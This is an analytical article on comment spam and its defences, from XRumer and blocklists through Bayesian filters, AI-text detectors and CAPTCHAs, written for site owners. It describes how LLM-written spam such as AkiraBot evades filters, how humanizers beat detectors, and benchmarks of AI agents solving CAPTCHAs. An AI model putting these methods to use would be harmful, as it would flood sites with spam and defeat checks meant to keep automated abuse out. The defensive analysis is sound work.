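# Comment-spam defences and the policing of AI agents online

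## How comment spam works and what AI agents change

Comment spam is unwanted messages posted in bulk on blogs, forums, wikis and web forms, usually for profit. A typical message offers vague praise for an article and links to a pharmacy or a casino. Bots post nearly all of these messages. A bot is any program that makes web requests or posts without a person carrying out each step.

Most bots have nothing to do with spam. A crawler, for instance, fetches many pages to index them, copy them or train an AI model on them, and search engines depend on crawlers. Cloudflare, which relays and screens traffic for many websites, counts search indexers and health checkers as "good" bots and reserves "bad" for activities such as spamming, scraping without permission and trying out stolen passwords (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). An AI agent is a bot in which a language model chooses the steps towards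 a goal, often on behalf of a user. Every bot has an operator, the person or company that runs it and is responsible for what it does.

Blogs and guestbooks began to fill with spam around 2003 because Google ranked a page partly by how many other pages linked to it, and an open comment box let any stranger put a link on someone else's respected page for free. In *The Nuts and Bolts of a Forum Spam Automator* (2011), Shin, Gupta and Myers noted that such links bring visitors directly to the spammer's site and also raise its search ranking. They added that a forum with useful content is a safe host because nobody can blacklist it or take it down. A comment could therefore earn money even if no person ever read it, as long as a search engine's crawler found the link.

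The defences came in roughly this order. Slashdot and some other communities had let members score one another's comments since the late 1990s. In October 2003 the blogger Jay Allen released MT-Blacklist, a plug-in that refused comments containing web addresses known from earlier spam. Bloggers added CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs) and held comments back for approval. In 2005 the large search engines agreed to ignore links carrying a "nofollow" label, and the filtering service Akismet began to pool reports of spam from many blogs. From 2008, sites such as Stack Overflow made newcomers earn their privileges, and during the 2010s commercial services began to score visitors by their browser, connection and behaviour. Draft standards for bots to sign their requests date only from 2025.

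### When a post pays

All of these measures act on the same sum. A spam post pays when

(chance that it survives and is acted on) × (value of the action) > cost of the post.

Filters and moderators reduce the chance that a spam comment stays up. The nofollow label was an attempt to make spam comments less valuable to spammers, and CAPTCHAs and limits on posting speed make them harder to post in bulk.

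The best-known measurement of these quantities comes from email. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) stated the same condition for direct marketing, then set out to measure the unknown term, the share of messages that end in a sale. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Storm's master servers sent orders to these computers through relays. The researchers ran eight such relays and replaced the links in the messages passing through with links to a harmless copy of the spammers' pharmacy site. Nobody could buy anything on the copy, so a visit to its purchase page counted as a sale.

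In 26 days, almost 350 million pharmacy emails produced 28 sales, or about one for every 12.5 million messages. At an average price near $100, those sales would have brought in $2,731.88, or less than $8 per million emails, and the pharmacy programme would probably have kept half of it. Spam delivery cost a little under $80 per million emails, so a spammer who hired the service would have lost money. Kanich and colleagues calculated that the service would have had to be twenty times cheaper for hiring it to make financial sense.

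Storm kept sending spam anyway. The researchers argued that its owners also advertised the pharmacy, so they paid for programmers but not for delivery. They estimated that their relays handled about 1.5% of the network. Scaled up to the whole network, the campaign's revenue would have been around $3.5 million a year. They warned strongly against applying their conversion rate to other settings, and comment spam is different because a link can make money there even if nobody buys anything. But their inference from the thin profit margin seems to apply to comment spam too. If spammers barely break even, a defence can drive them off a site without blocking every message.

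### XRumer, step by step

For blogs and forums, the equivalent of Storm's machinery was a commercial program called XRumer. It was one of the most popular programs of its kind, perhaps the most popular, when Shin and colleagues analysed it. They used the demonstration version because properly testing the full one would have meant spamming real forums. They let it post to their own forum, recorded its traffic and relied on its documentation for the rest, so parts of what follows come from the maker's description of the product.

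A companion program, Hrefer, first finds targets by sending a list of keywords to search engines. It reads the results pages as a browser would, since the search engines' official interfaces return fewer results and might expose the spammer. The keywords matter because a message that fits a forum's theme is less likely to be filtered out. The spammer then writes a template. A string such as {Hi!|Hello!|What's up!} produces different greetings, and other commands insert typing errors or choose the language by the country code in the forum's address. These variations are meant to defeat filters that look for identical messages.

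Next, XRumer fills in the registration form with an invented name and interests, waits for the activation email and activates the account. If the spammer hasn't supplied any email accounts, XRumer opens some on Gmail. When it encounters a CAPTCHA, it tries its own solver first. If that fails, it passes the puzzle to the spammer or to a paid solving service.

Some forums don't let users post links until they have made five to ten legitimate posts. XRumer gets round this by using one account to ask a question and another to answer it, so that the advertisement looks like advice someone had asked for. A newer function, still in testing at the time, picked real questions on the forum and answered them with text copied from elsewhere on the web.

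To place a post, XRumer looks for a topic that matches the spammer's keywords, such as "to rent" for a property site. If there is none, it tries sections with names like "Off topic", and then the most visited discussion. Blogs usually have no topic sections, so there it usually ends up choosing the most visited discussion. The program sends its traffic through proxies that hide the spammer's address, discards any proxy that leaks it, and by default refreshes its proxy list every 30 minutes. It then checks the returned page to see whether the post went up, and reports success rates by forum software and country domain.

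XRumer can get the advertised site a link even if a moderator deletes the post. Web requests can include a "Referer" line naming the page the visitor came from, and XRumer can put the advertised site there. Some servers published statistics pages listing these referring sites, and a search engine that crawled such a page would count the entry as a link.

The program was still rigid. It supported a dozen forum packages and services. On an unfamiliar form, it collected the field names and left the spammer to fill in the values, which its makers called "self-learning". It could also be detected by small mistakes, such as sending an empty cookie on its very first visit, which a real browser does not do. Of the five programs that Shin and colleagues compared, only XRumer could handle an unknown platform at all or build up a posting history. Because the programs were so rigid, they advised forums,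 in the long run, to make their registration and posting forms differ from one another, so that no program could hold a database of them.

### What an AI agent does differently

That advice is now out of date, because an agent can read a page and work out what an unfamiliar field is for, much as a newcomer does, without a database. XRumer handled registration and posting package by package, but an agent can use general skills for both.

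The writing of spam has changed as much. XRumer's templates varied the wording of one message, whereas a language model can reply to the particular thread it is posting in. During the probation period, an agent can write its own answers instead of copying old ones. When something fails, the agent can read the error message and try another way, while XRumer produced a table of success rates for its owner to interpret.

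There seems to be no public analysis of an agent-run comment-spam campaign comparable to the study of XRumer, so this comparison relies on what agents do elsewhere. A spammer using an agent still has to pay for email accounts and internet addresses that sites will accept. Every step the agent takes also uses computing time, whereas filling in a template uses almost none.

Agents save the hours a person once spent on synonyms, unknown forms and account histories, though they do not make each post cheaper. Some invented figures show why that saving can be enough. Suppose a link that survives and gets counted is worth five cents. A template post costs a hundredth of a cent and succeeds once in a thousand tries, so on average it returns half of what it cost. An agent's post costs a whole cent but succeeds half the time, so it returns two and a half cents on average. On these figures, agents are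 better suited to well-defended sites with attentive readers, where templates had stopped working, than to abandoned guestbooks.

The other difference is that an agent's visit can serve the site's own interests, whereas no forum ever gained from a visit by XRumer. An agent may be checking an order for a customer, or filling in a contact form for someone who finds forms difficult. *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites figures from DataDome, which sells protection against bots, showing that monthly AI traffic to login pages on its network grew more than eightfold in the first half of 2026. The article links this growth to such assistants. But an authorised assistant checking an order can at first look just like a program trying to break into the account.

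*AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that DataDome examined a sample of traffic from Meta's agent Muse and found that 8.9% of requests reached login pages, payment systems, account creation or online forms. The article also covers a survey of 300 leaders in US financial services by Fingerprint, which sells tools for identifying devices. In that survey, 79% said they had detected malicious bots posing as legitimate assistants or search crawlers, and 40% said their main fear was losing customers by blocking real assistants. Both worries are reasonable, and a rule that blocks all automation would shut out real assistants along with the impostors.

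### Blocking the wrong visitors

Any detector makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends on how common abuse is. If 100 of 10,000 visitors are abusive, a detector that catches 95% of abusers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else will block 95 abusers and 198 legitimate visitors. These false positives make up about two thirds of everyone blocked. For abusers to make up even half, the detector would have to flag less than 1% of legitimate visitors.

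If half of the 10,000 are abusive instead, the same detector stops 4,750 abusers and 100 legitimate visitors, so 98% of its blocks are correct. An unprotected comment box is closer to this second case, since it may well receive more spam than comments, while a shop's front page is closer to the first. A tool that works well on the comment form can therefore do real damage when the owner turns it on for the whole site.

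Real error rates may be much higher than 2%. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly flagged real traffic, producing "soft block" rates of 7% to 15%. A soft block usually means an extra check or a reduced page rather than a refusal, so it does less harm to each visitor. Those rates would still inconvenience between 693 and 1,485 of the 9,900 legitimate visitors above in order to catch fewer than a hundred abusers.

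AI agents add a kind of false positive that better detection of automation cannot prevent, because some automated visitors are now legitimate. Suppose 300 of the 9,900 legitimate visitors are AI assistants acting for customers. A site that blocks all automated visitors would turn away all 300, even if its detector made no errors.

### How much traffic is automated

To apply this arithmetic, a site owner needs to know who is visiting. Published figures differ, but they show automated traffic growing faster than human traffic. Pogorelec reports that between July 2025 and June 2026 DataDome saw malicious bot activity rise by 124%, traffic from AI agents and language-model crawlers by 82.3%, and human traffic by 13.2%. According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), HUMAN Security, another seller of bot protection, found that automated traffic of all kinds grew by more than 23% in 2025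 and human traffic by about 3%, while AI-driven traffic nearly tripled. HUMAN also found a 7,851% rise in a year for agents that click links and fill in forms, but this started from almost nothing, and such agents remained a tiny part of the total.

Estimates of the automated share of traffic are harder to reconcile. DataDome put bots and AI agents at about 26.5% of the requests it analysed. According to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network is now automated. Thales, a French security and defence group, and Akamai (2026), which delivers and protects websites as Cloudflare does, have also published figures near one half.

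| Figure | What it covers | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| DataDome, in Pogorelec | Requests to more than 75,000 customer sites, July 2025 to June 2026 | 26.5% |
| Cloudflare, in Osmonbekov | Requests for web pages, June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Thales, in Osmonbekov | Bot traffic in its 2026 report | 53% |
| Akamai | Commerce traffic on its network, AI bots only, December 2025 | 47.9% |

The gap exists partly because each firm monitors different sites. DataDome's customers have chosen to buy bot protection, Akamai's figure covers only commerce, and no company observes the whole web.

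The unit of counting matters at least as much. The headline figure in Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* covers only requests for HTML pages, the documents that hold a page's text and structure, and bots make most of those requests. Across all web requests on the same network, bots accounted for only 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to an extract in *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). The share is probably lower because a person's browser fetches dozens of images and scripts along with each page, while a crawler often fetches only the page.

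The number of requests also differs from the number of visitors. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, IBM engineer Sandi Besen says that one question to a research agent can set off some 20 searches. Her colleague Rynne Whitnah adds that, in a manner of speaking, scrapers and search indexers outnumbered people online long ago. The way traffic is classified as bot or human can also change overnight. On 24 September 2026, Cloudflare's bot share jumped by about two percentage points in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The analyst who extracted the data suspected a change in classification, because visitors in three unrelated countries were unlikely to change their habits on the same day.

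Cloudflare and DataDome both sell bot protection and benefit from rising bot traffic, which is a reason to read their headline figures with some care. This shared incentive hardly explains why DataDome's figure is half of Cloudflare's. Detection systems also bias the figures downward because, as Osmonbekov explains, they can count only automation that identifies itself or matches a known pattern, so an agent that passes for a person is counted as human.

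None of these numbers measures comment spam alone. DataDome found that spamming increased over the twelve months it studied, but web scraping accounted for 70.9% of the malicious bot traffic it recorded. The rest was split among spam, ticket scalping, password testing and attempts to knock sites offline.

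## Filtering by what a message says

Content filters classify a comment by its words and links. A program can check each comment before anyone sees it, which adds almost no work for honest visitors because they have no puzzle to solve. However, spammers can choose words that get past the filter.

### Word and address lists

The simplest filters, such as MT-Blacklist, refuse any comment that matches an entry on a list. An entry may be a web address, a phrase like "online casino" or a pattern that covers many spellings. Such filters can refuse legitimate comments. For example, one that bans the drug name "cialis" will also refuse a comment mentioning a "specialist", unless it checks for whole words.

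Someone also has to keep the list up to date. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel (2005), in *Blocking Blog Spam with Language Model Disagreement*, found that word patterns worked fairly well at the time but expected them to become less effective as spammers improved, as had already happened with email. Lists of banned internet addresses were easier to get round, because spammers could post through proxies.

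The collected spam shows how spammers dodged word lists. One comment put a random number before a string of betting keywords so that no two copies matched. Another placed a joke by the novelist Douglas Adams above a link to a pharmacy. No sensible word list would ban the words in the joke, so only the link could identify the comment as spam. A third came from a malfunctioning bot that posted its own template, with the choice of "Cool", "Nice" or "Rulezz" still showing.

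### Naive Bayes

A filter can also learn from examples. The site owner supplies comments already sorted into spam and real ones, and the filter counts how often each word or phrase occurs in each group. It then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely a new comment is to be spam.

Suppose that 90% of the comments a blog receives are spam, and that a certain phrase occurs in 20% of spam and in 1% of real comments. The probability that a comment containing the phrase is spam is

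(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.181 ≈ 0.994.

Out of 1,000 comments, in other words, 180 spam comments and one real comment contain the phrase.

Odds make it easier to include more words in the calculation. Before the filter reads a comment, the odds that it is spam are 9 to 1. The phrase is 20 times as common in spam as in real comments, so it raises the odds to 180 to 1. A naive Bayes filter multiplies the odds by such a ratio for every word. It is "naive" because it treats the words as independent, although "credit" and "card" often appear together.

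By contrast, a word that is ten times as common in real comments as in spam would lower the odds to 18 to 1. Spammers therefore learned to pad their advertisements with innocent text, as the pharmacy spammer did with Adams. Mishne and colleagues pointed out that comment spammers have more freedom to do this than email spammers, who have to persuade a person to buy something.

With a language model, a spammer doesn't need padding, because the whole message can read like an ordinary comment. Suppose that its wording is equally likely in spam and in real comments, say 5% in each. Then

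(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The probability is back where it started, so the wording no longer provides any evidence. An owner who blocks only comments above 0.95 will publish the spam, while blocking everything at 0.9 or above will also remove real comments with the same wording. More training examples wouldn't help while the two frequencies stay equal. In practice they are rarely exactly equal, since an advertisement has to mention its product somewhere, but fluent, on-topic text brings them close.

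### Comparing a comment with the post above it

A comment filter has one advantage over an email filter, because every comment appears under a particular post. Mishne and colleagues proposed comparing the language of the post, the comment and the page the comment links to. For each, they built a "language model", here just a table of how often each word occurs. Spam should stand out because a personal diary and a casino's page contain different words.

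Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a comment C and a post P is

KL(C‖P) = Σ p(w|C) × log( p(w|C) / p(w|P) ),

where the sum runs over all words w, and p(w|C) is the share of the comment that the word makes up. A word that is equally common in both texts adds nothing. If "casino" makes up 5% of the comment and 0.001% of the post, it adds 0.05 × ln(5,000), or about 0.43. A word missing from the post would mean dividing by zero, so the researchers blended each table with word frequencies from the web at large, giving the text itself a weight of 0.9.

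The method then fitted two bell curves to the scores of all the comments under one post, one for comments close to the post and one for comments far from it. A comment counted as spam if it was more likely to belong to the far group. An owner could move the dividing line to lose fewer real comments, but more spam would then get through. The method did not need to learn from examples already sorted into spam and real comments.

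The test used 1,024 comments from 50 blog posts, and the researchers had classed 692 of the comments as spam by hand. For lack of time, they compared comments only with the posts, not with the linked pages. Their best setting classified 83% of the comments correctly, but a filter that called everything spam would have scored 68%. It also blocked 87 legitimate comments. Mishne and colleagues reported this as 8.5% of all comments, but it is 26% of the 332 legitimate ones, an error rate few blog owners would accept.

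Many of the errors involved comments of three or four words, such as "That sounds cool", which have hardly any vocabulary to compare. Most had no outside links, so misjudging them wouldn't affect search rankings, as the researchers noted, though it would still annoy the people who wrote them.

Mishne and colleagues also foresaw that spammers could respond by having a bot copy phrases from the post, much as a modern language model can write a comment on the post's subject. But if the bot matches its comments to every blog, the same casino receives links from comments about gardening on one site and tax law on another, and a search engine that records links across the web can easily detect this pattern.

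### Pooling reports from many sites

Someone running a single blog can't see where else a link has been posted. Akismet gets round this by checking comments from many sites against one shared database. It comes with new copies of WordPress, the blogging software, but site owners still have to switch it on.

Akismet's *The spam filter WordPress ships with* includes an invented moderation queue in which a courteous comment on a baking post ends with a link to some beginner's tips. The filter marks the comment as spam. An honest commenter could have written the same words, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the same link appearing on hundreds of other blogs.

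Akismet says it has blocked more than 574 billion pieces of spam, and it advertises an accuracy of 99.99%. The headlines collected in Akismet's *Milestone* show the count growing from two billion to five hundred billion. The accuracy figure is harder to use because it combines missed spam with wrongly blocked comments. On a blog where 99% of comments are spam, a filter could be 99% accurate by blocking every comment.

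### AkiraBot

A pooled filter works best when the same message keeps coming back. *AkiraBot* (2025), a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a program that avoided this repetition. AkiraBot sent messages through small businesses' contact forms and chat boxes, offering to improve their search rankings.

AkiraBot collected text from each target website and passed it, along with a template, to GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The model returned a sales message that briefly described the business, so each site received a different message. Ordinary scripts controlled each step and the model only did the writing, so AkiraBot was not an AI agent in the full sense.

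The program's logs show that it targeted more than 420,000 sites. The logs from January 2025 list over 80,000 sites as successes and about 11,000 as failures. A success probably means only that the site's form accepted the message, not that anyone read it. The 420,000 and 80,000 totals come from different sets of logs, so dividing one by the other would not give a success rate. Tens of thousands of accepted messages is still a lot for a program that used a cheap model, to which OpenAI later cut off access.

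AkiraBot's messages had to say where to buy the service they advertised. SentinelLABS judged the web domains to be the easiest thing to block, even though AkiraBot rotated them. It published a list of 34 known domains, about one for every 12,000 targeted sites. Most contained some form of "Akira" or "ServiceWrap", the two names under which the service was sold. Anyone who could compare a few thousand messages would have seen the same few names repeatedly, but a business owner who received a single polite one had little reason to suspect it.

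### Spam without a link

Some spammers don't need to include a link. Volunteers at Archive of Our Own (AO3), a large fan-fiction site, keep a running list of the comment spam they encounter. The 30 March 2026 version of AO3's *Spotlight on Policy and Abuse* describes twelve types, most of which would work without a link.

In one type of spam comment, a supposed artist praises a story, asks friendly questions and then suggests moving to a chat service such as Discord, where the author ends up paying for pictures that are AI-generated or don't exist. Another type falsely warns that AO3 is about to delete works to save server space. Others insult the author, threaten to publish a home address or demand that the author add minority characters. One comment offers code "for protection" that would delete the documents on the reader's hard drive.

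Much of this spam has no obvious way of making money. Blocking links or labelling them nofollow would not stop the threats, since their senders seem to want only to alarm the reader. The threats share at least one weakness with advertising, though, because the same false story goes to many authors. When an author marks a guest comment as spam, the report also helps train AO3's automatic filter to reject similar comments.

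Commercial spam can also come without links. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), brands plant favourable posts on Reddit, a network of discussion forums, hoping that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini will mention those brands. Reddit is among the sources that chatbots cite most. This kind of spam may need only a product name in a believable sentence.

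### Detecting AI-written text

If spammers now use language models, one defence is to detect text the models wrote. For long texts, this works much better than it used to. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's general-purpose model, each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found that Pangram and its competitor GPTZero very rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT as AI-written.

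The documents that Desai and colleagues used averaged 751 words, however, and few comments are that long. Many detectors give each token (a word or part of a word) a score and take the average. An average over a few tokens varies more from text to text than an average over many, so a short human comment can cross the line by chance. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out the size of the effect. If a detector wrongly flags a share α of human texts at length n₀, and the typical human score doesn't change with length, then at length n it will wrongly flag

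1 − Φ( z × √(n/n₀) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the cut-off that gives α at the original length. A 1% error rate at 200 tokens becomes about 12% at 50 tokens.

They also tested three open detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. The table shows the results for Binoculars, the best of the three. The middle column uses a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens, and the right-hand column uses a separate 5% threshold for each length.

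| Length in tokens | Human texts wrongly flagged, one threshold | AI texts caught, threshold fitted to length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% |

Adjusting the threshold for text length protects honest writers, but the detector then misses nearly nine in ten of the shortest AI texts. Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should give no verdict when a text is too short to judge. Their AI texts came from small, older models and their detectors are not the newest, so a site could probably do better today.

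In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tested detectors under conditions closer to a spammer's. They gave language models the past messages of real Reddit and Telegram users and had the models reply in the same threads in those users' style. The generated messages averaged 136 characters, and existing detectors reached an AUC between 0.60 and 0.70. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random AI message higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

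A detector that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained on their own examples did far better, scoring 0.97. But when they tried it on messages from real AI-run Twitter accounts, which it had not seen in training, its score fell to 0.71. A site that trains a detector on last year's spam should expect a similar drop when spammers change models.

Future detectors may well close this gap, but they would still only detect the use of AI. A site owner wants to know whether a comment is abusive, and honest people use AI too. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model polish 642 published research abstracts. Detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the polished abstracts, depending on the detector and the period. The researchers then ran their AI-written versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to escape detection,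 and Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of the results.

These were academic abstracts, and the polishing went beyond correcting grammar. But the incentive would be the same in a comment section. Spammers have a reason to disguise their use of a chatbot, because they lose money on every blocked post, while people who use one to tidy up their English have no reason to hide it.

AI use among honest writers limits how well even a perfect AI detector could separate spam from honest comments. Suppose that half of a forum's incoming comments are spam, and that AI helped write 80% of the spam and 20% of the honest comments. Out of 1,000 comments, a perfect detector would flag 400 spam comments and 100 honest ones, and let 100 spam comments through. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 4, compared with 20 for the telltale phrase above. If honest people used AI as much as spammers do, the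 ratio would fall to 1. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that newspapers have already moved toward wider AI use.

### Language models as filters

The other defence is to use a language model to classify each comment by its purpose, which doesn't depend on exact wording. AkiraBot's messages were all worded differently, but they all tried to sell search rankings to strangers, and a model should be able to detect that.

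The evidence so far is mixed. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Qwen 2.5 72B on emails, and both had persistent trouble telling spam from wanted mail. When the researchers added information about links, senders and attachments, the models got better at recognising phishing (messages that try to steal passwords or money) but let more ordinary spam through as valid. This isn't very surprising, because a phishing email contains a deception that a careful reader can find, while the same sales offer may be spam to one person and useful to another.

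Desai and colleagues paid $27 per 1,000 documents to have GPT-6.1 Sol judge who had written them. A spam check would cost less, because comments are shorter and it could use a smaller model, but it still makes sense to have a blocklist remove the obvious cases first. A forum that sends every comment to an outside model also gives away clues to who its pseudonymous members are. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments from the text alone.

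Reddit is the largest site to have published results. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that its automated systems block 23 million views of spam a day, catch about 25,000 posts and comments and cancel close to two million fake votes. Reddit says language models help it find "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). It also checks new accounts and asks suspicious ones to prove that a person is behind them.

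These figures show that Reddit removes a great deal of spam, but not how much it misses or how many honest comments it removes by mistake. They also don't separate the work of the language models from that of the account checks. Reports of the headline number also differ. In June 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that its systems blocked "up to" 23 million spam views a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21 Huffman reveals 23 million spam views blocked daily*. By July, the headline on Hutchinson's article put the number at "more than" 23 million.

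Reddit also said that users were seeing 20% less spam. Engadget reports this as a drop from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, while Hutchinson reports it as a drop from the previous year. Users were therefore still seeing about 80% as much spam as before. Reddit also has a commercial interest in appearing free of spam because, as PPC Land points out, it sells advertising on the strength of its authentic conversations.

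### Signals that outlast good prose

A spammer can easily vary the words of a message, but a sales message has to direct readers to something, such as a website, a Discord account or a named product, and setting up a new one takes money or time. A filter that counts how often unrelated comments point to the same place therefore still works when every comment is well written. AkiraBot, which used a few dozen domains, is the clearest example.

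People recommend shops they like, so repeated links to the same shop don't prove spam. Mishne and colleagues noted that many online shops receive both honest and spam links, so blocking every mention of a shop would punish its real customers. It would also let a dishonest competitor get the shop banned by posting spam that links to it. The pattern around the links distinguishes a spam campaign, such as dozens of new accounts recommending the same shop in the same week on unrelated forums.

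Nobody can see that pattern from a single comment box, so pooled services like Akismet have become more useful as spam has become better written. These services will have to compare the meaning of messages as well as their words and links, so that a thousand differently worded warnings about deleted stories count as one campaign. Pooling helps less against someone who targets a single forum, because other sites have no matching comments.

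For those cases, a moderator or a language model can check whether the comment adds anything to the discussion. A correct answer passes and an empty compliment fails, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The test needs to be lenient, since friends do write "That sounds cool" to each other. Comments that answer a question well but also recommend a product, which XRumer's makers could only fake, are harder to judge. A site can keep the answer and delete the recommendation, so that the spammer gains nothing from supplying a useful comment.

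## CAPTCHAs and other tests of being human

Unlike a content filter, a CAPTCHA tests the visitor trying to post rather than the message. The name dates from 2000 and stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". As Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues explained in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), a computer must also be able to generate and mark the test easily. This lets a site issue millions of new puzzles without employing anyone to check the answers.

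The idea of a CAPTCHA is a little older than the name. According to the United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*, the search engine AltaVista put a puzzle on its form for submitting web addresses in 1997, and spam there fell by 95%.

### From distorted text to invisible scores

The early puzzles showed a few distorted letters for the visitor to type. As programs got better at reading them, designers distorted the letters further, until people had trouble too. Image grids came next. In Google's reCAPTCHA v2, for instance, the visitor picks the squares with a bus or a traffic light from a grid of nine or sixteen. Interactive puzzles require a movement, such as sliding a jigsaw piece into a gap or rotating an animal until it faces the right way.

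The newest CAPTCHAs seldom show a puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score between 0.0 and 1.0, based on the visitor's browser and behaviour. The site decides what to do with low scores, and the default threshold is 0.5. Cloudflare's Turnstile also checks the browser in the background.

Invisible scoring is now the most common form of CAPTCHA. For *Broken Gates* (2026), Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues searched the landing pages of about 350,000 popular sites for four major CAPTCHA services and found at least one on 35,786 sites. Of these, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors invisibly, and 25% used v2. The true number is higher, because many sites put CAPTCHAs only on sign-up or checkout pages.

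Most of the puzzles that visitors do see are image grids. In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected puzzles from 2,095 sites and simulated a visitor who follows links from site to site. Grids of nine or sixteen pictures made up about 71% of the CAPTCHAs this visitor would meet.

### Paying people to solve puzzles

Spammers first answered CAPTCHAs with software. Motoyama and colleagues tested XRumer, a forum-spamming program, and found that its October 2008 version could solve the standard puzzles of several major forum packages. The makers of those packages changed their puzzles, and by 2010 XRumer could solve the standard puzzle of only one. Its author had connected it in August 2009 to services that paid people to solve CAPTCHAs.

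A CAPTCHA-solving service receives the picture from the spammer's program, shows it to a worker and sends back what the worker types. The work needs no training and anyone with an internet connection can do it, so wages fell quickly. In 2007 a worker could earn $10 per thousand puzzles. By 2010 the usual rate was 75 cents per thousand, and some workers earned 50 cents.

Motoyama and colleagues bought CAPTCHA answers from eight services for up to five months. Prices ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand. Half of the answers arrived within 14 seconds, and all but one of the services were right 86% to 89% of the time.

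Software had trouble competing with these prices. The researchers imagined a program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30% of puzzles of one type. For the same money, workers at 50 cents per thousand answers would supply 20 million, so the program would need more than 65 million attempts to break even. The site would probably have changed its puzzle long before then. The owner of one solving service told the researchers he had tried software and called it "a big waste of time".

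When a spammer pays a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the test correctly detects a human, but that human is not the one behind the sign-up or comment. Krebs on Security (2012) concluded that CAPTCHAs would not prevent automated sign-ups and spammy comments while people were willing to solve them for pennies a day. CAPTCHAs still make spamming more expensive, but they don't stop spammers who are willing to pay.

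Prices have not changed much since. Ousat and colleagues list seven services that charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand CAPTCHAs, depending on the service and the puzzle. Many services now combine software with human workers. In the researchers' tests, the services solved the puzzle-based CAPTCHAs every time but averaged only a 23% success rate on reCAPTCHA v3, which has no puzzle to pass to a worker.

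### Specialised bots against people

By 2023, programs built for a single type of CAPTCHA could match or beat people at solving it. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka et al., 2023) compared the performance of 1,400 people, who solved 14,000 puzzles, with that of the best bots in earlier research.

| CAPTCHA | People, seconds | People, accuracy | Bots, seconds | Bots, accuracy |
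|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, click only | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA, image grid | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha, image puzzles | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |

The comparison makes the bots look somewhat better than they are. Each bot's figures come from a separate paper with its own sample of puzzles, some of them several years old. The human accuracy figure for distorted text actually measures how often people who saw the same picture typed the same answer. Still, *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) compared a bot and a person under the same conditions and found no significant difference in how many challenges each needed to get through.

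### What AI agents can solve

These bots were built for particular kinds of puzzle, so a site could defeat them by switching to another. An AI agent can read the instructions on a puzzle it has never seen. In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an agent called Halligan that used general-purpose models and had no training on particular CAPTCHAs. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges of 26 types. In a separate 30-day test, it solved 70.6% of live puzzles from human solving services.

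Other tests from 2025 gave lower figures. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 225 puzzles of 20 types. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0% of them, while people solved 93.3%.

Roundtable, a company that develops tools for verifying humans, tested three models of that year on Google's reCAPTCHA v2 demonstration page. In its report, *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. GPT-5 did worst largely because it reasoned for so long and changed its selections so often that challenges timed out. A trial could include several challenges, and the agents attempted 388 images in 75 trials. If each model had 25 trials, as the percentages suggest, 36 trials succeeded, and the agents attempted nearly eleven images for each success.

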